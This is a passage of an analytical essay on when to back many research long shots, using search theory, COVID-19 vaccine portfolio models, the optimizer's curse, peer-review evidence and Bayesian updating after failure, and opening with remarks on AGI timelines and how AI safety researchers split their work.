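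Benson-Tilsen doubts that early scenarios offer so much leverage. If AGI is five years away and alignment is extremely hard, very little that anyone does now will help. This is probably his most important disagreement with people who concentrate on short timelines. Early scenarios deserve a great deal of attention if a few years of good work could make AI safe, because so few people have time to do that work. But if alignment takes decades, the same work may add almost nothing, even though the danger is greater.

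In the interview with Wiblin, Ord accepted that work on short timelines has special advantages, because it is more concrete and more neglected and prepares for the period when society is least ready. But he rejected the advice that everybody should choose projects that produce results within a year or two. He would rather people specialise, with some preparing for an early arrival and others building institutions or fields that take longer. One person can sensibly plan for a single period as long as the whole community doesn't plan for the same one.

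Many of these people will have prepared for the wrong date. The common mistakes listed in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a summary of the interview, include choosing a plan that minimises regret instead of one that maximises impact. Someone who works on reprogenetics may well see AGI arrive while the first amplified children are still at school, but that alone wouldn't show that she chose badly.

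Benson-Tilsen goes further and wants intelligence amplification to be a top priority for reducing the risk from AGI. His arithmetic doesn't establish that, because it leaves out how much money and work it takes to save a year. It better supports a small programme, if the programme's supporters can answer the objections about safety and consent. Adding a few geneticists would hardly reduce the effort going into scenarios where AGI arrives early, but moving a large share of AI safety researchers to the programme would.

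## When does it pay to back many long shots at once?

Some specialists in AI risk can prepare for advanced AI to arrive early while others prepare for it to arrive late. A funder with enough money can similarly back several routes to a single goal. If only one route has to work, the funder must decide whether to try them all at once or one at a time, and if so in what order.

### Which option to try first

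The economist Martin Weitzman solved the first problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). He imagined closed boxes, each with a prize of unknown value. The searcher knows the odds for every box and pays a fee to open each one. She can open as many as she likes, one at a time, but keeps only the best prize. In research, opening a box means developing a technology far enough to learn how good it is.

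Each box has a reservation value, z. Suppose the searcher already holds a prize worth z. Opening the box gains her something only if it contains more than that, and what she gains is the excess. The reservation value is the z at which the expected excess equals the fee:

cost = E[max(x − z, 0)]

where x is the prize in the box and E is the average over its possible values. She should open the box with the highest z first, and stop once her best prize is worth more than the z of every box still closed.

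*Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) describes a student choosing among three schools. Each visit costs 0.25 and reveals how much that school would be worth to her.

| School | Possible values | Average value | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% chance of 1, 50% of 2, 25% of 5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| B | 50% chance of 3, otherwise 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 5% chance of 10, 28% of 1.5, otherwise 0 | 0.925 | 5 |

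For school C, only the value of 10 exceeds z, so 0.05 × (10 − z) = 0.25 and z is 5. For school B, 0.5 × (3 − z) = 0.25 and z is 2.5. The student should visit C first, although it has the lowest average value and a 95% chance of disappointing her.

To see why, suppose she has offers only from B and C. If she starts with B, she will visit C as well, because even if B turns out to be worth 3, a 5% chance of gaining 7 more is worth 0.35, which is enough to justify the visit. If she starts with C, the long shot, and finds a 10, she can skip B. She ends up at the same school either way, so the only advantage of starting with C is a 5% chance of ending the search early and saving a visit. That raises her expected gain from 1.6375 to 1.65. The advantage is also small in Weitzman's own example, about two new ways to manufacture a product, where the right order raises the gain from 55.9 to 56.3.

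The order doesn't depend on how bad the bad outcomes are. If C's middling value were 4 instead of 1.5, its reservation value would still be 5, since a student who already had something worth 5 would ignore a 4.

For a programme that yields a prize R with probability p and otherwise nothing, at a cost of c, the formula becomes

z = R − c/p.

When several programmes would yield the same prize, the one with the highest chance of success per dollar goes first, so a long shot goes first only if it is cheap. If a vaccine is worth 100, a candidate with a 10% chance and a cost of 2 has a z of 80, while one with a 30% chance and a cost of 10 has a z of about 67.

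Weitzman's rule assumes that people search one option at a time, that only the best find counts, that one result reveals nothing about the others, and that there is time to try everything worth trying. The last assumption matters a great deal for urgent problems. If the student could visit only one school and had to choose it, she would gain 1.25 on average from B but only 0.675 from C. Weitzman expected a binding deadline to favour safer options for this reason. He also noted that if a project yields a return during the search, it may be best to start with a cheap, low-risk one.

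Doval later relaxed one of these assumptions by letting the student enrol at a school without visiting it, which can change the best order of visits. This doesn't apply to vaccines, which nobody can use before they are developed. A more useful extension for research covers options investigated in stages, as in clinical trials. Beyhaghi and Cai (2023), in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, report that a version of the rule still works. After each stage, the searcher recalculates that option's reservation value, then continues with whichever option has the highest.

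### Trying everything at once

Suppose that each vaccine candidate has a 15% chance of working, independently of the others, and that a test takes a year. If a funder tests n candidates together, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.85^n.

If each vaccine candidate independently has a 15% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 56% with five candidates, 80% with ten, 89.7% with 14 and 91.3% with 15. A funder who wants a 90% chance of a vaccine therefore needs to back 15. With a deadline a year away, a funder who tested one candidate at a time would have time for only one, and so only a 15% chance.

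Without a deadline, the funder could test the 15 in turn and stop at the first success. It would pay for about six tests on average but might wait 15 years. Testing all 15 at once would mean paying for about nine more tests, but the vaccine would arrive an average of 3.9 years sooner, counting cases where none works as zero. Testing them all at once is therefore better if having the vaccine a year sooner is worth more than about 2.3 times the cost of a test.

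These figures assume that the candidates fail independently. But they would all fail if the virus changed too quickly for any vaccine to work. The next table keeps each candidate's own chance of success at 15% and varies the chance of a shared problem that would make them all fail.

| Chance of a shared problem | Success with 5 candidates | With 15 candidates | With 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
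| None | 56% | 91% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 54% | 84% | 90% |
| 50% | 42% | 50% | 50% |

Adding candidates can't raise the funder's chance of success above the chance that there is no shared problem. If a shared problem is 50% likely, going from 15 candidates to 50 adds almost nothing to the chance of success. The money would do more good spent on an approach that the problem wouldn't affect.

### The vaccine portfolio of 2020

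In May 2020 the economists Susan Athey, Michael Kremer, Christopher Snyder and Alex Tabarrok urged the American government to back 15 to 20 COVID-19 vaccine candidates. Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution post *In the Race for a Coronavirus Vaccine, We Must Go Big* quotes their newspaper article. Based on past success rates, they thought two or three candidates would be too few, and that a 90% chance of success required many more. They proposed spending about $70 billion. By their estimate, the pandemic was costing the US economy $150 billion to $350 billion a month, so even at the lower figure, a successful programme would pay for itself if it ended those losses two weeks sooner.

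Under their plan, firms would test many vaccines at once and build factories while the trials were still running. Firms normally wait for the results, because a factory for a failed vaccine may be worthless. The team expected early building to save three to six months. Marginal Revolution's *AcceleratingHT* (2020) described a global version of the plan, in which wasting most of the capacity was acceptable.

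That post put the loss to the world economy at $350 billion a month, the same as the team's upper figure for the United States alone, which is a sign of how rough the early estimates were. By August, Athey, Baker and colleagues (2020), in *Covid-19 Vaccine Investment Strategy for Developing Countries*, valued each month saved at about $500 billion worldwide, excluding deaths and illness. They based this on a World Bank forecast of $12 trillion in losses over two years.

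Vaccine makers had much less to gain from speed than society did. Athey, Castillo and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics* that the capacity the world built was worth an average of about $6,200 for each person it could vaccinate in a year. Doubling it would have added about $870 for each extra person. Firms received only $6 to $40 for each person's vaccine, and the price was the same whether they delivered in one month or twelve.

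In *Preparing for a Pandemic*, Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021) worked out how many vaccine candidates a country should back. They assumed that a vaccine could fail at any of four levels, and based the chances of failure on past records and interviews with experts. One level is the platform, the general technology a vaccine uses, such as an inactivated virus or mRNA that carries instructions for making a viral protein.

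| Where the problem arises | Assumed chance of failure, August 2020 |
|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccines in general | 10% |
| The platform | 20% for most, 40% for mRNA, 60% for DNA |
| The type of vaccine within the platform | 20% |
| The individual vaccine | 50% in phase 3 trials, 68% in phase 2, 77% in phase 1, 86% before human trials |

An inactivated-virus vaccine in phase 3, the last stage of trials, therefore had a 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 28.8% chance of success, the highest of any candidate. An mRNA vaccine at the same stage had a 21.6% chance.

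Athey and colleagues then built a portfolio by repeatedly adding whichever candidate did most to raise the chance of at least one success. These are some of the steps:

| Order of selection | Platform | Its own chance | Added chance | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Inactivated virus | 28.8% | 28.8 points | 28.8% |
| 2nd | Viral vector | 28.8% | 19.6 points | 48.4% |
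| 3rd | mRNA | 21.6% | 10.0 points | 58.4% |
| 5th | Protein subunit | 18.4% | 5.0 points | 70.8% |
| 9th | Inactivated virus | 28.8% | 1.7 points | 80.7% |
| 15th | DNA | 9.2% | 0.5 points | 85.8% |
| 20th | Protein subunit | 13.2% | 0.2 points | 87.3% |

If all 20 had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have been 98%. Shared problems make total failure about six times as likely, nearly 13% instead of 2%. Shared problems also explain why an mRNA vaccine came third even though other inactivated-virus vaccines had better odds. A second inactivated-virus vaccine would have added 9.8 points, slightly less than the mRNA vaccine's 10.0, because one problem with the platform could have caused both inactivated-virus vaccines to fail.

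Ahuja and colleagues calculated that the United States should back 27 vaccine candidates, with larger factories for the more promising ones, at a cost of about $56 billion. Britain and Germany should back 21 each, Chile 12, and the average low-income country only one or two. If capacity had cost four times as much, the best American portfolio would have had 12 candidates. Halving each vaccine's own chance of failure would have reduced the number only from 27 to 25.

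The value of the last few candidates is less certain. In a simpler calculation that gives every candidate enough factory capacity to supply the whole country, Athey and colleagues find that going from five candidates to 15 costs $124 billion more and raises the chance of success by 15 percentage points. The expansion is worth its cost if succeeding three months sooner is worth more than $825 billion. They conclude that it is, but they count the gain to the whole world. Based on losses estimated in May 2020, three months were worth between $450 billion and about $1 trillion to the United States, so for that country alone the ten extra candidates would have been worth their cost only near the top of the range. Other countries could have used the factories afterwards, so there is reason to count some of their gains too.

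Long shots also make prizes an expensive way to pay for research. Suppose the government covers 85% of a factory's cost and the firm recovers the rest through a bonus on each successful vaccination. A firm with an 18.4% chance of success needs a bonus of $33, and one with a 9.2% chance needs $66. If the government can't tell the firms apart, it has to offer everyone the higher bonus. Ahuja and colleagues therefore recommended that the government pay most of the cost in advance and leave firms a share just large enough to discourage those with no realistic chance of success.

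### What governments bought, and what worked

Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme, spent $18 billion on six candidates. In the model, even the best six had about a one in four chance of all failing. Marginal Revolution's *Operation Warp Speed Needs to Go to Warp 10* (June 2020) argued that officials were narrowing the list too early. It accepted that one of the leading candidates would probably succeed but called for some long shots too, since "a small probability of a very big gain is still a big gain". A long shot offers that gain only if it might succeed when the leading candidates fail, because otherwise the country would have a vaccine anyway.

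Outside forecasters were also cautious about timing. In October, *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions* (McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues, 2020) estimated from interviews with 16 experts that there was a 50% chance of a fully approved vaccine by the end of April 2021 and an 85% chance by the end of that year. The estimates excluded emergency authorisations, which allowed several rich countries to start mass vaccination in December 2020.

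Four of the six Warp Speed candidates eventually received emergency authorisation in the United States, and a fifth received a similar approval in the European Union. The model had implied only an 11% chance that at least five of six would succeed, even with no shared problems and every candidate in phase 3. But success in the model required reaching large-scale production quickly, as well as authorisation. Pfizer delivered only half the 40 million doses it had projected for 2020, and Johnson & Johnson had manufacturing problems.

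Some backed candidates did fail. Developers abandoned a University of Queensland vaccine, which Australia had agreed to buy for $1 billion, because it made recipients test falsely positive for HIV. Ahuja and colleagues had expected several failures like this one. They accept that they may have been too pessimistic about each vaccine or underestimated how closely the results would be linked, or that the world may have been lucky. Athey and colleagues add that officials may have had inside information about which vaccines would work, though no one can tell skill from luck with a single portfolio of six.

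In hindsight, the shortage of factories mattered more than the shortage of candidates. Ahuja and colleagues estimated in February 2021 that their recommended investment would have provided capacity to vaccinate 7.1 billion people a year with the approved vaccines, instead of the actual 3.75 billion. They projected that the world would then have finished vaccinating in October 2021 instead of June 2022, a gain of $1.14 trillion. They also acknowledged that diversification had "so far not been critical" because so many vaccines worked. That doesn't mean it was a mistake to want more candidates in the spring of 2020, when nobody knew which would work.

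A funder that can't afford the whole portfolio still has good reason to buy part of it, because the first few candidates provide most of the benefit. With half the recommended budget, the United States would have backed 18 candidates and kept about 91% of the net gain.

### Problems with no known route to a solution

By August 2020, developers were working on 142 COVID-19 vaccine candidates. Economists could look up how often similar vaccines had succeeded at each stage and estimate the cost of a factory. Most of the proposed money was for testing and producing vaccines that already existed, at least in the laboratory. The money could speed up the work because people already knew what to build.

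Nobody has such a list for a problem that no known method can solve. Ahuja and colleagues similarly distinguish building vaccine capacity from meeting a substantial research challenge, where it is harder to estimate costs or judge whom to fund. They think a prize is better suited to the research challenge, because only those who expect to succeed will invest their own money. But a prize may not attract anyone if every approach is a long shot, since each firm would need a very large reward to justify the risk.

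Candidates are also more likely to all fail for the same reason when nobody understands the problem. In the model, there was only a 10% chance that every vaccine would fail against COVID-19, as might have happened if the disease had proved as difficult as malaria. For a problem nobody knows how to solve, that chance could be 50% or 90%, and twenty teams working on versions of the same mistaken idea would be little better than one. The vaccine case therefore supports funding many candidates when there are several credible routes and every month is valuable. If there are no credible routes, the first task is to find some, and the 2020 calculations don't estimate what that would cost.

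### Hits-based giving

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) suspects that philanthropy is a "hits business", in which a few enormous successes provide much of the total benefit and make up for many failures. It is therefore willing to fund ideas that go against conventional wisdom and some expert opinion. This differs from its work on GiveWell, which recommends charities with strong evidence behind them.

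A second successful vaccine adds much less than the first, whereas successful grants for different purposes can all add their full value. Twenty grants that each have a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths will prevent 10,000 on average, whether or not their results are linked. If the grants are independent, there is a 12% chance that none succeeds. If they all depend on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be as high as 90%. Spreading the money makes the total more predictable but doesn't raise the average. Each grant still has to be worth its cost, because funding many that aren't makes an overall loss more certain.

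A hits-based funder will also find it hard to learn from its failures. Suppose it believes that a tenth of its grants will succeed, but only a fiftieth will. It would then have a 67% chance of seeing twenty failures in a row, but the chance would still be 12% if its belief were correct. The funder could go on making poor grants for years while treating each failure as part of the plan. This risk is serious because the foundation itself suspects that its estimates are too optimistic. A hits-based funder needs to check its reasoning and the early progress of its grants, because the final results will be too few and too late to learn from.

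### Judging a long shot by what the field already covers

A person choosing what to work on usually adds one project to a portfolio that other people have already started. If one success is enough, then

added chance = P(this project succeeds and every other one fails).

Suppose a researcher could start an unpopular project with a 5% chance of success, while the rest of the field has a 60% chance of solving the problem. If her project is independent of the others, it raises the chance that someone solves the problem by 5% × 40%, or 2 percentage points, because the others have a 40% chance of failing. She could instead start another project on the most popular approach, with a 20% chance of success. But if another team would also succeed in 90% of the cases where hers did, it would also add only 2 points. The two choices are equally good, although the second is four times as likely to succeed.

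The ninth vaccine in the table had the same 28.8% chance of success as the first, but it added only 1.7 percentage points to the chance that at least one would succeed. Its developers could truthfully have told a funder that no candidate had better odds. To see how little it would add, the funder would have needed to know which other vaccines were being backed.

Here too, the field can be diverse while each researcher specialises in one approach. Similarly, a donor with $1,000 can give it all to the project that most needs it, because her gift is too small to change which project that is. But a government spending billions should spread its money, because each candidate it funds reduces how much the next would add to the chance of success.

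An approach may have few people working on it because it is hopeless, so a gap in the field isn't enough to make a project worthwhile. In the example, the unpopular project would add only 0.4 points if its chance of success were 1% instead of 5%. Other researchers may also be about to fill the gap. If ten of them notice it in the same month and all move into it, the last may add little more than she would have on the popular approach.

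## How well can anyone judge long shots in advance?

In the last example, the researcher's unpopular project was as good as the popular approach if it had a 5% chance of success, but much worse at 1%. She might find it very hard to tell which figure is right. Every case for a long shot depends on an estimate like this, and people usually make many such estimates before settling on the most attractive one.

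### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a funder compares three programmes, each really worth 100. Its estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 40, and are too high as often as too low. If the funder picks the programme with the highest estimate, that estimate will average 134. The programme will fall short of its estimate by 34 on average, even though none of the three estimates was biased. With 30 programmes to choose from, the highest estimate averages about 180, because there are more chances for a large error.

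Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It resembles the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the builder who wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the cost.

The curse weakens when the options really do differ. Smith and Winkler's correction of 2007 gives figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. It measures both the spacing and the disappointment in standard deviations of the estimation error:

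| Gap between neighbouring true values | Chance of picking the best option | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

The original paper had put the disappointment at a gap of 1 at only 0.22, because of an error in the simulation.

A funder can choose well and still be disappointed because they expected too much from the chosen option, as the statistician Andrew Gelman explains in his blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026). If all the estimates are equally noisy and the funder has no other information, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet.

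When some estimates are noisier than others, the funder may also choose the wrong option. titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulates a charity evaluator comparing 15 well-studied programmes with 15 speculative ones. The true effects of both kinds have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per $1 million. The errors have a standard deviation of 50 lives for the well-studied programmes and 200 for the speculative ones. On average, these assumptions give the following results:

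| Programme with the highest estimate | Estimated lives saved | Lives really saved |
|---|---|---|
| Among the 15 well-studied | 194 | 155 |
| Among the 15 speculative | 388 | 78 |

In 93% of the simulations, a speculative programme had the highest estimate, and it was usually the wrong choice. The evaluator would have saved nearly twice as many lives by ignoring the speculative programmes.

titotal corrects the estimates with a formula from Smith and Winkler. Since the average programme in this example achieves nothing, the evaluator multiplies each estimate by

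weight = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true effects)²)

where each spread is a standard deviation. The weight is 0.8 for the well-studied programmes and 0.2 for the speculative ones. An estimate of 250 lives for a well-studied programme becomes 200, while an estimate of 400 for a speculative one becomes 80. After the correction, the evaluator picks a well-studied programme about 90% of the time and makes the right choice between the two kinds about 75% of the time.

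In the model, the true effects of speculative programmes vary no more than those of well-studied ones. A hits-based funder believes they vary more, because a few speculative programmes succeed enormously. If their true effects had a standard deviation of 200 lives instead of 100, the weight would rise to 0.5, and the most promising of the 15 would save about 245 lives on average, more than the best-looking well-studied programme. So noisy estimates are a reason to avoid long shots only if the noise is large compared with the real differences between them.

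### Karnofsky's argument for shrinking estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a similar argument about donations in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He objected to donors who multiply several rough guesses together and give to whichever charity scores highest. He thought they should combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what they would have expected before seeing it, and stay closer to the prior when the estimate is rougher.

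He illustrates this with BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers by their reviews. The site in effect gives every beer ten extra reviews at the average score, which was then 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70. Without the adjustment, the beer with three reviews would rank higher.

The same reasoning has a striking effect on extravagant claims. Suppose a donor's prior for the value of an action has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Somebody claims that an action is worth X, but the estimate is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. If both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the adjusted value is

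X / (X² + 1).

A claim of 1 is then worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1 and a claim of 100 about 0.01. This was Karnofsky's answer to Pascal's mugging. He thinks discounts that look cautious often fail, because a donor who assumes that a claim of X has a 99.99% chance of being worthless still values it at X/10,000, which grows without limit as X does.

Toby Ord replied in the comments that he agreed with adjusting estimates. If someone scores 150 on one IQ test, he wrote, we should expect a lower score on the next. But he thought some quantities do not follow a normal distribution or its variant, the log-normal, in which the logarithm follows a bell curve. This matters for long shots because only about one result in 30,000 in a normal distribution lies more than four standard deviations above the average. Yet vaccination in poor countries can save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than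 typical health spending in rich ones. A donor with too narrow a prior would have dismissed an accurate estimate of its benefits.

Another commenter, David Barry, calculated how much the width of the prior matters. He took a published estimate that charities treating the parasitic disease schistosomiasis could save a life for $100, and assumed that 95% of them do worse than this. If the middle 95% of charities differed in cost-effectiveness by a factor of ten, a typical one would save a life for about $260; if they differed by a factor of 10,000, it would take about $4,500. Donors who accepted the same published estimate could therefore differ by a factor of 17 on how much a typical charity spends to save a life.

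In *On Fudge Factors*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson accepted the statistical point but objected to using it against conclusions that merely sound odd. Few people choose charities to do the most good, so common sense about charity is a poor guide to which charities do. He also wanted evidence that the people making these calculations hadn't already allowed for how rare great successes are, because if they had, adjusting again would count the same doubt twice.

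It may also be impossible to choose the prior well. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), by a former GiveWell analyst, argues that the correction works for organisations with many past forecasts and measured results, which funders of novel causes rarely have. When the writer tries to estimate the chance that people will learn to emulate a whole brain on a computer during his lifetime, he starts with one in 10,000, changes it to one in 100 and settles on one in 1,000. He thinks it is a mistake to treat such a number like the odds of a coin toss.

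Karnofsky also doubted that a formula could usually make the adjustment, and preferred openly stated intuition. But intuition can err too, and a funder who relies on it may reject whatever seems strange. GiveWell has since used explicit discounts in some cases. The main evidence that treating children for worms raises their later income comes from follow-ups to a single experiment, so GiveWell multiplies the measured effect by 0.13, according to titotal. That number is easier to question than an unexplained feeling that an estimate is too good to be true.

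### What reviewers' scores predict

Research funders can compare many of their past judgements with results. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asks panels of scientists to score each application. In *Big names or big ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) compared these scores with the publications, citations and patents from more than 130,000 grants awarded between 1980 and 2008.

Grants with better reviewer scores tended to have better results, even after Li and Agha controlled for the applicant's publications, previous grants, institution and career stage. Among funded projects, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations. Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research* reports that a grant with a score ten points worse was 19% less likely to produce a high-impact paper and 14% less likely to produce a patent. Reviewers therefore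 seem to learn something from a proposal that isn't in the applicant's CV.

Another team reanalysed 102,740 of these grants, comparing only those with scores in the best 20%. Within that group, the scores were poor predictors of which grants would be more productive. The two results are compatible, because an average difference can be clear across a huge number of grants even if it is little help in predicting how any one of them will turn out, and because it is harder to rank strong proposals than to separate them from weak ones. But at the time the NIH was funding only about the top 10% of applications, so its panels often had to choose between proposals whose scores barely helped predict which would be more productive.

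Both studies cover only funded grants, so they don't show what the rejected applicants would have achieved. They also measure success mainly by publications and citations, so a project that produces nothing for fifteen years and then a cure would look like a failure for most of that time. Shaw concludes that reviewers can predict results about five years ahead, but not beyond. If so, their scores would be even less useful for such a project, though reviewers might be able to judge its first stage.

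Someone deciding whether to back a long shot also needs an estimate of its chance of success, not just a ranking of proposals. A panel may correctly judge one proposal more promising than another without knowing whether the better one's chance of success is 1% or 0.1%. As with hits-based grants, even a long run of failures would do little to show which figure is right.

Averaging reviewers' scores can put unusual proposals at a further disadvantage. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, point out that agencies typically do this, while novel ideas are less likely to get high marks from every reviewer. Suppose five reviewers mark proposals out of ten. A safe proposal that gets a 7 from each of them beats a novel one that gets three 10s and two 2s, which averages 6.8. A funder looking for rare successes might prefer the novel proposal. But reviewers also disagree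 about bad ideas, so the funder would need to find out why two of them marked the novel proposal so low.

### Choosing people and tolerating failure

A funder can avoid some of these forecasts by choosing scientists and letting them decide what to work on. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American foundation, appoints investigators for renewable terms of several years and tolerates early failure. NIH project grants are usually shorter and tied to a more specific plan. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared 73 Howard Hughes investigators appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards and worked mostly on NIH grants. They gave more weight to the award winners whose earlier careers most resembled the investigators'.

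After their appointment, the Howard Hughes investigators published 39% more papers than the comparison group, and 96% more papers that ranked among the most-cited 1%. They also published about 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, after adjusting for the papers' age. More hits and more flops are what one would expect if the longer funding encouraged them to take more risks.

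The comparison was not randomised, however. The Institute tries to pick people who are about to do outstanding work, and its reviewers may have noticed signs of promise that don't appear in publication records. Its investigators also received generous funding and prestige along with the freedom to fail. The study is a good reason to tolerate failure among scientists who have already excelled, but a weaker reason to think that the same terms would help an average applicant. It also doesn't show that the Institute could tell in advance which projects would succeed.

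### Famous successes and long failures

People who defend long shots often point to the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. In 1942 its leaders did not know the best way to produce enough fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, so they considered five methods and pursued several at once. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, they built plants to separate the useful form of uranium with magnets and by diffusion. At Hanford, Washington, they built reactors to make plutonium. Late in the war they added another diffusion process, and engineers passed partly enriched uranium from one plant to the next because the methods worked better together.

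By August 1945 the Manhattan Project had produced both a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb, at a cost of about $2 billion. As engineering, it succeeded remarkably quickly. But the project had been urgent because its founders feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and Germany surrendered in May, before either bomb was ready.

The search for an HIV vaccine also began with high hopes. In April 1984 the American health secretary, Margaret Heckler, said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. More than forty years later, no HIV vaccine has been licensed. Merck stopped giving its candidate to volunteers in 2007, and later analysis suggested that it had made some of them more likely to catch the virus. In 2009 a trial of about 16,000 people in Thailand found that another vaccine reduced infections by roughly 31%. A modified version gave no protection in South Africa,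 and researchers stopped vaccinations there in 2020.

The search for an HIV vaccine still produced useful results. Researchers learned a great deal about antibodies that can block many strains of HIV, and they built networks of trial sites that later tested COVID-19 vaccines. Meanwhile, other researchers developed drugs that control HIV and can prevent infection. A fair assessment of the vaccine programme would include the antibody research and the trial networks, but also what the same money could have achieved if spent on drugs.

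Neither case shows how often long shots succeed. People hear about the Manhattan Project because it worked, while most failed programmes are much less well known than the search for an HIV vaccine. If 5% of long shots succeed, and people are ten times as likely to remember a success as a failure, about 34% of the long shots they remember will be successes. Someone who estimates the success rate from memory would then put it at almost seven times its true value.

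Fischer thinks a past record can help people decide whether to continue a line of research, but warns against judging old decisions by today's standards. Heckler's forecast looks foolish now, but in 1984 vaccines had already worked against smallpox, polio and measles, and researchers did not yet know how quickly HIV changes or how well it hides in the body.

### How to improve an estimate

Past cases are more useful when someone collects them before knowing how they turned out. Such a group is called a reference class. For a vaccine, one might list every candidate that entered human trials in a given decade and count how many succeeded. The estimate can depend heavily on the class chosen. In 1984, an optimist could have compared HIV with viruses that already had vaccines, while a pessimist could have compared it with infections that the body rarely clears without help. Karnofsky had the same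 difficulty choosing a prior for a deworming charity, which could come from other deworming charities, health charities or charities in general. If different classes give very different estimates, an estimator should report the whole range.

A range is most useful when the funder knows which value would change its decision. In the earlier choice between a safe programme and a long shot, the funder thought its budget would raise the long shot's chance of success by 3 percentage points, and a rise of 0.2 points would make the two options equally good. Suppose that similar grants typically add 0.1 points, and that about two thirds of them fall within a factor of three of this. Suppose also that the funder's own estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Karnofsky's method, applied to orders of magnitude, then gives the estimate a weight of only 0.2 and lowers the middle of the funder's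 range from 3 points to about 0.2.

But the expected gain depends on the average rather than the middle value, and the average is about 0.34 points because a few of the possible values are much higher. With a prize of 1,000, the long shot's expected gain is about 3.4, compared with 2 for the safe programme, so its advantage has shrunk from fifteenfold to less than twofold. If better evidence confirmed the estimate of 3 points and reduced its likely error to a factor of three, the average would rise to about 0.76 points and the expected gain to 7.6. The funder might therefore do well to pay for better evidence before committing the whole budget.

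It makes sense to examine the leading candidate most closely, since its estimate is the most likely to be too high. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends trying to prove that the apparent winner isn't as good as it seems. Karnofsky reported that the more GiveWell examined cost-effectiveness estimates, the more unwarranted optimism it found. *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* describes major problems that GiveWell found in one of the most prominent sources of such estimates for aid.

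Several separate arguments for a programme are better than one if they don't share a weak assumption. Coverage Critic suggests asking experts who think about the problem differently and favouring projects whose effects are visible early enough to test the model.

An estimator should also find out which assumption affects the result most. One way is to break a plan into steps, estimate each step's probability, and then change the estimates one at a time. This can mislead if the steps are arbitrary. If someone gives every step a 50% chance, dividing a plan into five steps gives an overall chance of about 3%, while dividing it into ten gives about 0.1%. Each step should be something that could fail by itself, and its probability should assume that the earlier steps have succeeded.

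If a programme looks worthwhile only because one step is given a 10% chance of success rather than 1%, people should spend their time investigating that step. For the HIV vaccine, the crucial assumption was that a vaccine could make the body do what it almost never does after a natural infection. More precise estimates of trial costs or the number of lives at stake would not have shown whether that was possible.

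## When should people carry on with a plan that will probably fail, and when should they stop?

Researchers have searched for an HIV vaccine for more than forty years. Their failures could mean that no vaccine will ever work, or only that the problem is harder than people hoped in 1984. A funder considering the next trial has to decide how much weight to give those failures.

### How much a failure should lower the odds

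Suppose there is a 50% chance that a problem has a solution. If it does, finding it takes between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years, with each order of magnitude equally likely, as in the model of unknown difficulty. Researchers spend 100 researcher-years on the problem without finding a solution.

If a solution exists, they had a one in three chance of finding it by then and a two in three chance of failing. If none exists, they were certain to fail. Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising a probability after new evidence, gives

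P(solvable, given the failure) = (0.5 × 2/3) ÷ (0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.4.

So a hundred wasted researcher-years lower the chance that the problem is solvable only from 50% to 40%. The failure says little because it was likely either way. The same calculation at other points gives these results:

| Researcher-years spent without success | Chance that the problem is solvable | Chance that 10 more succeed | Chance that doubling the total succeeds |
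|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 40% | 0.83% | 6.0% |
| 1,000 | 25% | 0.11% | 7.5% |

Some evidence, such as a missed milestone, justifies a much larger fall in the estimated chance that a problem is solvable. Suppose that researchers who have not solved a problem after 100 researcher-years would have had an 80% chance of reaching some partial result by then if the problem is solvable, but only a 10% chance if it is not. If they have no partial result, the chance that the problem is solvable drops from 40% to about 13%. This works only if somebody named the milestone in advance, because it is easy to find a partial result afterwards and call it progress.

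Failure is also stronger evidence against a plan when people had expected the problem to be easy. If the programme's founders had been sure that any solution would take at most 200 researcher-years, the same 100 years of failure would lower the chance from 50% to 19%. A proof of impossibility can settle the matter at once. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that nobody can square the circle with a ruler and compass, which made the number of earlier attempts irrelevant. Most such proofs rule out only one method, so they are a reason to change methods.

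### Why the next attempt can look better after each failure

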